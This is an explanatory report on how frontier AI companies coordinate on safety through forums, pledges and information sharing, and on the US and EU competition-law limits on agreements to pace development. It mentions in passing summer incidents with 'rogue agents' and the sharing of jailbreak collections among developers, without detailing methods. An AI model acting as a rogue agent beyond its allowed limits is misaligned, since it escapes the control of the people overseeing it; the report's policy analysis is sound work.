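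Champions, as well as the money, helped bring Minnesota's agencies together. People from the university and a civic group, the Citizens League, went around the cities to solicit a proposal and nudged a reluctant state transportation department into taking part. Bryson and colleagues think the partnership would probably never have formed without these champions.

Once Minnesota had its grant, the state department took over most of the work. Meetings that had shaped the proposal turned into briefings, and one interviewee no longer thought of the project as a partnership. Power had shifted to those who controlled the money, which Bryson and colleagues say is common. A champion who finds a rich sponsor for a forum may therefore reduce the other members' influence.

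This case is limited evidence because it covers one project that won its grant, so it can't show how often champions work just as hard without success. The federal transportation department also helped pay for the study, and the researchers worked at the Humphrey Institute, whose own policy program was one of the groups they credited.

Later research hasn't settled the matter. Bryson, Crosby and Stone updated their review in 2015. Britto's *How a closer connection between practice and research can advance cross-sector collaboration* summarizes the update's main point as that there has been progress, but significant advances are still needed. A systematic review, *Integrative public leadership*, kept 25 articles from hundreds of search results. It used Crosby and Bryson's theory as a starting point for sorting them but did not test it.

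### Stewards, mediators and catalysts

"Champion" covers several jobs that call for different skills. Ansell and Gash (2012), in *Stewards, Mediators, and Catalysts*, returned to the subject of leadership five years after publishing their model of collaboration. They focused on the people who lead a forum from day to day and described three roles:

- A steward brings people together and protects the fairness of the process.
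- A mediator handles disputes, explains the members to one another and repairs trust.
- A catalyst sees something valuable that the members could do together and gets them to do it.

Ansell and Gash interviewed ten people who led or worked with American workforce investment boards. A 1998 law created these boards and required employers, unions, colleges, local officials and social services to run job training through them. Every board therefore had the same powerful sponsor, but some collaborated just enough to satisfy officials, while a few formed long-term partnerships with their neighbors. Ansell and Gash think much of this difference was due to the boards' leaders. If they are right, a forum with a sponsor but no champion may exist formally but do little.

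The interviewees described leaders who made sacrifices to earn trust. One urban county always received most of the money in its regional partnership, so its leader let other counties administer some of the joint grants. Another leader shared a grant that he was almost certain to win alone. A third noticed that small towns were losing faith in the partnership and organized activities purely for their benefit. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent might be a leading company letting a smaller rival chair the group on jailbreaks and take credit for the results.

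Catalysts work on the content. One leader couldn't interest employers in adult literacy because they saw it as a social service. The leader commissioned an outside report on what better literacy would be worth to the local economy and shared it widely, and people who had shown no interest before began to listen.

Ansell and Gash also distinguish professional facilitators, who come from outside, from "organic" leaders, who belong to one of the groups involved. An organic leader knows the subject and the people but may not seem neutral. In the Wombat Forest in Australia, the government chose a community officer who had campaigned for years for sustainable logging. He knew everyone and wanted an agreement, but some participants opposed him from the start. The meetings included screaming matches, and the project failed. A neutral outsider might have done better, though the conflict was older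 than the project and anyone might have failed to resolve it.

In a group working on health care law in Georgia, a respected Republican legislator lent his reputation and brought people together, while law professors ran the discussions and gave everyone the same information. A forum of AI companies could do the same, with a well-known executive to get the others to come and an outsider to run the meetings.

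The interviews are weak evidence for this. Ansell and Gash found their ten interviewees through people involved in a project on workforce leadership, and the interviewees were describing their own work. Ansell and Gash also warn that people tend to credit or blame leaders for outcomes that have other, less visible causes.

### Who has played these parts in AI

| Who | As sponsors | As champions | Main weakness |
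|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | NIST founded its consortium; President Trump backed the White House accord | President Macron gathered support for the Paris call | Their priorities change, especially after elections |
| Chief executives | Their companies founded and fund the Frontier Model Forum | Hassabis and Amodei published plans for the industry | Rivals may doubt their motives |
| Forum directors | Little money or authority of their own | They run meetings, draft documents and speak for the forum | Members pay their salaries |
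| Foundations and donors | They helped to fund the AI Safety Fund | Non-profits helped to organize "Pacing the Frontier" | They have no models to test or share |
| Employees | Only senior ones control money or policy | They signed "Pacing the Frontier" | Most can't commit their employers |

Chief executives stand out because they can be both sponsors and champions. When Sam Altman of OpenAI told the G7 summit in June 2026 that countries needed an "international forum" to agree on rules for AI (Newsday, 2026), he was arguing for something his company could also help to pay for. But he and his counterparts are organic leaders in a group of competitors, much as the community officer was in the Wombat Forest. Rivals may wonder whether a chief executive favors a rule because it suits his company's next model.

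The Frontier Model Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, came from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, rather than a member company, which makes him closer to a professional facilitator. Ansell and Gash would expect someone in his position to be good at keeping the process fair, but less able to attract members or push them toward something new. For that, the Forum probably depends on executives and senior researchers inside the companies.

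### A letter and an essay

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They didn't call for a pause. They argued that the companies were close to automating AI research, that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the means to coordinate a slowdown.

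The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that signatories to the appeal include Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, and Meta AI's chief scientist. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the appeal.

The signatories didn't all want the same thing. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to panic in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. The text's champions did well to get people with such different views to sign it, though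 leaving the tools undefined made this easier.

Employees who speak out also take a risk. The champions Bryson and colleagues describe sometimes went around their superiors to reach a sponsor, which could have alienated both the superiors and the sponsor. Employees who sign alongside a thousand colleagues are safer than those who write alone, and safer still when their chief executive has also signed.

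The letter showed that senior people at competing companies would publicly support coordination, but it is hard to credit the letter with any change in American policy. The closest thing to the international effort its signatories wanted was France's Paris call in November, which the United States didn't sign. The call also deals more with testing, incidents and responsibility than with the pace of research.

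Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, echoed the letter's title but made more specific requests. He wanted outside evaluators placed inside AI companies, an antitrust waiver so that the industry could coordinate the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the first of these without waiting for others. Altman soon agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

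Within days, the essay drew a matching promise from a direct competitor, which the letter hadn't done with 1,200 signatures. The most likely explanation is that Amodei could make a promise for his company and Altman could answer for his. In terms of the contribution game, Anthropic offered to contribute first. But a promise to admit evaluators doesn't show that any have started work or can see what they need to.

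Amodei got much less for his other two steps. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The talks about a Standards Authority started before the essay appeared, so it didn't cause them, although it may have helped them along. The White House accord, which came 17 days after the essay, also asks companies to use outside auditors or evaluators. The essay might have influenced that, but so might the summer's incidents with rogue agents.

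### Who pays

A forum funded by dues can lose income whenever a member leaves. Suppose six companies pay equal dues. If one leaves, the forum loses 17 percent of its income, and the other five each have to pay 20 percent more to replace it. If dues depend on size and the largest member pays 40 percent of the total, the others would have to pay two thirds more to replace its share. In a forum with a hundred members paying equal dues, losing one would reduce income by only 1 percent.

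The risk of losing a member's dues can affect what a forum publishes even if no member threatens to leave, because its director can estimate the loss before deciding. The Frontier Model Forum's three-year membership commitment gives its staff some protection, but its board represents the same companies that pay the dues.

A forum funded by its members can safely publish general advice on how to test a model. Announcing that a named member's precautions were inadequate, or that a member should delay a release, would be much harder. Taking a position on laws is also difficult. Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree about them, and both their companies were paying members of the Frontier Model Forum in 2025, so the Forum could hardly campaign for either view without angering a funder.

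This argument is based on incentives, and there is no documented case of a member company using its dues to stop the Forum from publishing something. A more diverse set of funders doesn't remove the problem. Partnership on AI also has foundation money, but a participant still worried about its ties to Facebook. One advantage of dues is that companies are more likely to use research they pay for.

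A forum can say more by paying outsiders to do research. The Frontier Model Forum and several donors announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, with more than $10 million for independent researchers. The money came from the Forum's four founding companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, administered the fund until it closed in 2025, and the Forum then took over. The Forum wrote about grants for work on AI and biology in June 2025 and announced new recipients that December.

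Philanthropic money and an outside administrator both put some distance between the companies and the researchers, so changing the administrator brought the companies slightly closer to the researchers. A researcher who hopes for a second grant may hesitate to embarrass the people who awarded the first. The fund is also small. Its initial total was about a tenth of what the Defense Department gave Sematech each year, even before adjusting for inflation.

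Public money makes a forum less dependent on its members. In the 2024 budget, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the new US AI Safety Institute, so no company could threaten the institute by withholding dues. But the institute and its consortium still depended on the administration's support.

### How the NIST consortium changed sponsors

NIST's consortium was part of the Safety Institute and launched in February 2024 with more than 200 organizations. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the institute on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the following month.

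NIST kept the consortium but changed what it asked of members. In March 2025, Will Knight reported in Wired that a new version of the members' agreement no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills NIST wanted from members. The new version instead prioritized reducing "ideological bias", with the aim of promoting human flourishing and economic competitiveness.

In June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems. CAISI continued to examine risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but also had to defend American companies against what the administration considered unnecessary foreign regulation.

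After the change, a developer that had joined to learn how the government would test for cyber risks could carry on much as before, but a civil rights group that had joined to work on fairness now belonged to a body that had dropped the subject. Some of Sematech's members had left over a smaller change of direction. It isn't clear how many organizations left this consortium, or whether members simply stopped sending people.

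CAISI is busy, but it made its May 2026 agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI individually, and most of its publicly known testing is also with individual companies. It is less clear how active the wider consortium still is. The work that has clearly continued after the change of sponsor needs frontier developers, and the consortium's other members have less that CAISI needs.

Only 16 months passed between the consortium's launch and the institute's renaming. A company deciding how much to invest in a government-backed forum must consider that the next administration may want a different one. In the contribution game, that risk lowers the discount factor δ, even for a patient company.

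### The White House accord and the Paris call

Two presidents sponsored pledges on AI safety in the autumn of 2026, less than six weeks apart.

| | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| States that signed | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies that signed | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
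| Civil society groups that signed | None | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |
| Took part in the event without signing | Leaders from AMD, Microsoft and Palantir, and Amazon's founder | Leaders of Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the US treasury secretary |
| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None announced |
| Plans for further work together | Regular meetings on standards | A study of a new mechanism for international cooperation |

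The accord is one page long. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on what models can do, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board overseeing it all. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

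On 3 December, the companies agreed dates with officials for all four layers. (The White House's list of those present named SpaceX instead of xAI. Musk runs both.) CNA reported that by the end of the year, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for implementing its controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls. They will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, a weaker commitment than the others.

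These are real deadlines, and outsiders should be able to find out whether a company has hired an auditor. But the controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", which the companies and the government hadn't fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). Until they do, a company could meet every deadline and still monitor very little.

The Paris call sets no dates but covers more topics. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) explains that its signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in a public database. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to have ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, and they plan to set up secure channels for whistleblowers.

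Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both texts. Microsoft signed the Paris call but not the accord, although its chief executive went to the White House. Google and Meta signed only the accord. BetaKit also notes that China stayed out of the Paris call. According to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the European Union had no official representative at the meeting, even though it writes the common rules for three of the six signatory states.

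The reasons for staying out are mostly guesswork. Libnanews reported that Japan's prime minister stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which may be a polite explanation. The United States and Britain had also refused to sign the statement from the earlier Paris AI summit in February 2025, which China signed. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* says that Britain wanted more practical clarity on global governance and harder thinking about national security, and that the American government reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. Both governments may still have similar doubts about French-led declarations, but their reasons for refusing this time may differ.

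Neither text has created a lasting forum so far. The accord is closer, because its signatories have promised to keep meeting, have already met the government again, and have tasks to finish by January. Finishing those tasks on time could provide the early successes that Ansell and Gash consider useful. But the accord has no budget or permanent staff of its own, and it depends heavily on a single sponsor. Trump has called it "morally binding", but a company might take that seriously only while it worries about what he thinks.

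The Paris call has no body to manage it, but another sponsor could take it over more easily. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) reports that the call is open to new signatories. Its testing commitments are meant to build on an existing international network of government bodies that work on measuring and evaluating advanced AI, so some staff and meetings are already in place. Britain hasn't signed, but it wants AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027, and it could become a second sponsor if it decided to sign.

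The months after January 2027 will be more informative about the accord than the deadlines. The six companies have just made public promises to the president, so they have an obvious reason to attend the next meeting or two. If they are still sending senior people in the summer, when there is no deadline to meet and no publicity, the accord will have started to work as a forum.

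## What rivals may share and agree under competition law

Competition law limits what rival companies can agree to do together. A lawyer who is unsure where the limits are will probably tell delegates to say less than the law allows. Delegates who can't say anything useful have little reason to keep coming to meetings, so a forum needs to know which exchanges are legally safe.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

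In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about the risks of frontier AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting a model by tampering with its training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it, including who might be responsible and how they operate
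- capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief, explains that the Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow to connect the teams working on a given problem and give them only what they need. A narrow scope probably helps the lawyers too, because prices, customers and release dates don't fit into any of the three categories.

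Companies that receive information may use it for nine purposes, all of which have to serve safety or security. They include detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. If Anthropic sent Google prompts that defeat its safeguards, Google could train its own models to resist them, but it couldn't study them to copy a feature of Anthropic's product. The rule may be hard to apply in some cases. For example, members are allowed to use shared information to create training data that fixes a safety gap, but the same data might also make a model better at other things.

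None of these public documents describes how a report gets from one company to the others. The Forum says it built legal and technical systems that keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Presumably a security team finds a weakness, checks that it fits one of the categories, removes commercial details and sends it through the Forum's system to its counterparts elsewhere. But outsiders don't know whether the Forum's staff read the report first, whether every member receives it, how long this takes, or whether the sender is anonymous. Anonymity would spare companies embarrassment but would also make it harder for members to notice who never sends anything.

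By February 2026, members had shared information including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could have a harmless or a dangerous purpose. In May, it added that the sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms.

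Outsiders can't check any of these claims, because neither document gives the number of reports, describes a flaw that a member fixed or mentions an independent review. The claims would be true whether all six companies had sent hundreds of reports or two had sent nearly all of them and the other four had mostly just read them. The Forum has a good reason to keep the details secret, since a full description of a jailbreak would help attackers, but it could still publish how many reports members sent and how many of the six had sent at least one.

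The Frontier Model Forum believes that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will expose them to regulators, competitors or lawsuits. It therefore wants to keep sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a developer formally notifies a government body, usually because a law or order requires it. The Forum expects that companies would share less if telling it about a near miss also required them to tell a regulator. This is plausible, but the separation also suits the companies, because it keeps more of their near misses from the government.

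In February, the Forum planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership, and in May it was still working on this. A company that joined the exchange but not the Forum would get the warnings and might not have to pay dues.

### Pooling data on model copying

*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg Law, 6 April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models. The copying is done by distillation, which means sending a model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. This doesn't require breaking into the companies' systems, but it violates their terms of service.

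Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Two days later, FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a national security think tank in Washington, described the arrangement as a plan the companies had announced. FDD also recounts earlier accusations, all made by companies that compete with the firms they accused. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft accused it of copying from ChatGPT. Anthropic accused three Chinese firms in February 2026.

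Free riding is less of a problem when companies share warnings about copiers than in most safety work, because copying costs the copied company money. The copier gets some of a model's abilities without paying to develop them, and FDD points out that many of the leading Chinese models are cheaper than American ones or free. A warning about a copier therefore protects the recipient's revenue. It can also protect the sender's, because a copier that learns from any of the three companies' models may compete with all of them.

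Pooling also reveals patterns that no company could see alone. Suppose a copier sends 3 million questions to each of three developers through thousands of accounts. Each developer may notice nothing odd, but together they might find that the accounts share payment details or ask the same questions in the same order. This evidence is a club good, and a company that gains more from its own contribution than it spends has a reason to contribute even without the threat of future losses in a repeated game.

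The case therefore shows that close rivals will share information when doing so protects their business, but it is much weaker evidence that they would share information that mainly protects the public.

Evidence about suspicious accounts can reveal who an AI company's customers are, how much they use its models and what they pay. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce American competition law, issued a joint statement saying that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break it. According to FDD, the statement doesn't cover information that reveals important business details or affects prices, and this has made AI companies cautious. Felstead notes that Anthropic asked for official guidance on safety coordination in 2024.

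FDD wants the agencies to issue a new opinion on distillation, and it wants Congress to amend the law on sharing cybersecurity information so that it clearly covers AI companies. The Trump administration proposed a center where AI companies could share information about threats with each other and the government, but in February 2026 an official at the federal cybersecurity agency said there was no timeline for it.

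Ten days after Bloomberg's report, a journalist asked Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, about the companies' cooperation. He declined to discuss the case but said it was "certainly something that we monitor in the AI space" (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). He was also open to new approaches to new problems. A cautious lawyer wouldn't take this as either a threat or permission.

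It is safer for the companies to share evidence but decide separately how to act on it. If OpenAI tells Google about a suspicious account and Google decides by itself to close the same customer's account with Google, it is protecting its product. If the three companies agree not to serve that customer, they may be organizing a group boycott, which competition law also restricts.

### Testing each other's models

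In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published the results. Outsiders can therefore see more of this exchange than of anything members share through the Forum.

The tests covered only public models, which Felstead considers a possible shortcoming because customers were already using those models when the testers found a problem. But this also made the exchange safer legally and commercially. Any customer could have run similar tests, so neither company learned much about the other's plans. Testing an unreleased model would catch problems earlier, but it would also show a competitor what the company plans to release and perhaps when.

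Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's review of September's events, reports that by the autumn of 2026 the two companies were negotiating a binding contract to test each other's models. Each would let the other probe its commercial models through the interface that customers' software uses, and both would guarantee not to keep the other's data. That guarantee matters because a tester collects thousands of a rival's answers, as would a company trying to copy the rival's model.

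A contract would make the arrangement harder for either company to drop quietly than the pilot was. But the proposed terms still cover only models already on sale. Musk suggested that developers test each other's models before release, which would be more useful for safety but would need stricter rules about who sees the results.

### What American law prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a law of 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade. Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade a little, so the Supreme Court has long read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints. A court looking at cooperation between AI companies would in effect ask three questions:

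1. Did the companies agree on something? A company that slows down on its own initiative doesn't violate Section 1, even if its rivals then do the same. An agreement doesn't have to be in writing, however, and an informal understanding can be enough.
2. Is it a kind of agreement that courts condemn outright? If competitors simply fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, the agreement is illegal per se, meaning that the court won't consider its actual effects or the companies' good intentions.
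3. If not, does it do more harm than good to competition? Courts call this test the rule of reason, and they decide most antitrust cases this way.

The word "competition" in the third question is a problem for safety agreements. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable.

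One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of experts' opinions, thinks this ruling arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. If so, an AI company that tells a judge it slowed down for safety might be giving a reason the judge can't consider. It would do better to argue that the companies jointly produced something customers want and none could have made alone, such as a reliable safety test.

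Courts sometimes use the rule of reason even for restrictions on output. The Supreme Court did so in a 1984 case about college football broadcasts, because teams have to agree on some rules to have a sport at all. The college sports association that imposed the restrictions still lost. AI companies would probably find it harder to argue that their product depends on agreement between rivals, because they already sell models without agreeing on how fast to develop them.

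The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private parties can all bring antitrust cases, though only the Justice Department can bring federal criminal ones. Felstead cites the FTC's statement that businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits. These plaintiffs can claim three times the damage they suffered. A forum with White House support may therefore still have to defend itself against lawsuits from its members' customers.

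### European rules

Companies that sell their models in Europe must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits companies from making agreements or coordinating their behavior with the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements to limit or control technical development, which is a fairly close description of an AI slowdown.

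As with per se violations, officials don't have to prove that agreements with an anticompetitive object have harmful effects. Unlike with per se violations, the companies can still defend such an agreement by showing that it meets four conditions. It has to improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave a substantial part of the competition in place. A joint safety test could plausibly meet these conditions. An agreement by all the leading developers to slow down would have particular trouble meeting the last one.

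A general exemption also covers joint research and development, but competitors can normally use it only if their combined market share is 25 percent or less. The leading AI developers together could well exceed that limit.

Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether they meet the four conditions. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, writes that companies in Europe have nobody to ask for a waiver. The European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but companies have no right to receive it. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in September 2026 that she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could help them pace their work. Neither these talks nor a US government waiver would exempt companies from Article 101.

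### Four acts, from safest to riskiest

| Act | United States | European Union | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a jailbreak | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Including customer data or release plans |
| Building a common test | Probably lawful under the rule of reason | Probably lawful if outsiders can use it | Designing it so that outsiders fail |
| Agreeing on a release threshold | Uncertain | Uncertain, and the companies may have to meet the four conditions | Letting the companies decide who has passed |
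| Agreeing to slow down | Serious risk of being illegal per se | Probably a restriction by object | Having no specific danger or end date |

No court has ruled on any of these acts by AI developers, so the table is a judgment based on other industries and what lawyers have written. Mondaq's October 2026 review, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, compares sharing specific vulnerabilities and defensive techniques to the exchanges that the 2014 statement covers. Discussions about release timing, investment in training or the pace of innovation carry more legal risk, because they concern what companies produce and when.

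A common test leaves each company free to decide what to do about its results. The main danger is to companies outside the forum, because if customers begin to demand a pass, a test that only the largest developers can afford could exclude smaller ones. Any forum that tries to keep members by offering them something exclusive has this problem, since an excluded rival's complaint will look stronger as the forum's private material becomes more valuable.

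Release thresholds are the hardest to classify. Suppose three developers agree that if a model can give more than a set amount of help in planning a biological attack, they won't release it until its safeguards pass a second test. Each company can still release anything else, and can release the dangerous model once its safeguards are fixed. This looks like an ordinary product safety standard. But if every model in the next generation exceeds the limit and the safeguards take a year to build, the agreement would delay all three companies' products by a year, much like an agreed slowdown.

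Felstead works through four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers stop work when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little legal risk because the companies have agreed on nothing.
- The companies sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails. Felstead sees a considerable risk here, because the contract limits development and supply.
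- Each company hires the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure, including a failure by somebody else. Here one company's failure can stop another's product, but an independent auditor and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason.
- The law requires them to pause. Obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

The planned Standards Authority could face the same question as the shared auditor if its tests begin to decide when companies release their models.

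Holland & Knight, another law firm, argues in *AI Pacing Agreements* that the form of an agreement matters a lot. A promise to slow down together looks far worse to a court than a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Better wording is unlikely to help, though, if the companies have also privately agreed on the timetable.

### Ways to get legal protection

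The simplest option is to ask the government first. A company can describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The department may also decline to state its intentions. The FTC has a similar procedure for advisory opinions. These procedures suit a well-defined plan such as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which has fixed categories and permitted uses.

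A letter can't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its position. The letter also covers only the plan the companies described, so a forum that starts by exchanging jailbreaks and later wants to compare unreleased models would need to request another letter. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts asked for "prompt (!)" replies, since AI companies could be testing their next models before an answer about the current ones arrives.

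The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers more protection, but for fewer activities. Congress passed the original version in 1984 because companies said that fear of antitrust suits was holding back joint research. The law requires courts to judge joint research and the work of standards bodies under the rule of reason. Companies that notify both agencies can still lose a case, but they can limit the damages to the actual loss. If customers proved a loss of $100 million, the companies would owe that amount instead of $300 million.

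According to Felstead, the act would probably cover developers who design tests together or exchange technical benchmarks. But it applies to companies making or carrying out a contract, so it may not cover informal cooperation. It also excludes most exchanges of information about prices and sales, and agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products. A development pause would probably not qualify. Felstead suggests amending the act to allow time-limited pauses that respond to a specific danger and follow a transparent process that others can review.

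Congress could also exempt certain conduct from antitrust law completely, as it did in 2015 for private companies exchanging information about cyber threats for defensive purposes. Of these protections, only an exemption removes the risk of federal antitrust suits by private plaintiffs. The 2015 law may cover sharing information about a jailbreak that helps hackers, but probably not about one that helps someone grow a biological virus.

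Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a similar exemption for AI in 2026. It would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. One person familiar with the matter said that lawmakers had added it to the annual defense bill. In mid-September, Kitson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that progress was unlikely before the end of the year. The proposal as reported covers sharing information but not agreements to slow AI development.

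Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One recalled that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another thought guidance would be easier to correct than a law if the technology changed. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and published their answers without names or numbers, so the answers are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of opinion.

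Agencies can easily withdraw guidance, though. The two agencies had general guidelines for collaboration between competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024. In the guidelines, they promised not to challenge most groups with a combined market share of up to 20 percent, or most research projects that faced at least three independent competitors. Felstead observes that these limits wouldn't have helped frontier developers much anyway.

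### The argument over a waiver

Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated pause before Amodei's September essay. In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) pointed out that antitrust law was an obvious obstacle. In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." But the coordination he had in mind could go well beyond conversations. Holland & Knight's summary includes limits on the computing power companies use for training, how they structure training runs and how they use AI to improve AI.

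By contrast, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said on 15 September that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to do so. He compared the companies to airlines, which have long helped one another with safety while competing for passengers.

The two companies may disagree less than it seems. Lehane was defending talks about safety, which Asianet Newsable reports didn't appear to involve a broader agreement to slow or halt development. Amodei wanted room for agreements about the pace of development. OpenAI's view that companies may discuss jailbreaks without permission is compatible with Amodei's view that they need government help to limit training together.

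Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, spoke at Georgetown University on the same day as Lehane. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought they were asking for barriers to protect them from newcomers. He called this a personal opinion and said the president would set AI policy.

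In August, Ferguson had described competition between developers of language models as "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases as evidence (Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026)). An agreement to slow down would make those releases less frequent, which helps explain his concern.

But a slowdown by only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wouldn't necessarily protect their lead, because Meta and smaller developers would have time to catch up. Their lead would be much safer if regulation also held back everyone behind them, which is why Ferguson objected to combining a slowdown with regulation. Aidan Gomez of Cohere made a related objection, that a few companies with shared commercial interests shouldn't write the rules while protected by a waiver. Both objections are weaker against an exemption that only allows companies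 to exchange warnings, especially if any developer can take part.

The Justice Department was more welcoming. On 17 September, Stanley Woodward, who headed its antitrust division, said the administration was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover AI. Any frontier developer that wanted a meeting would get one, but none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that, by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. In mid-November, the Chamber of Commerce's experts were still discussing guidance as something the agencies might provide.

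Officials from the previous administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller likewise argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

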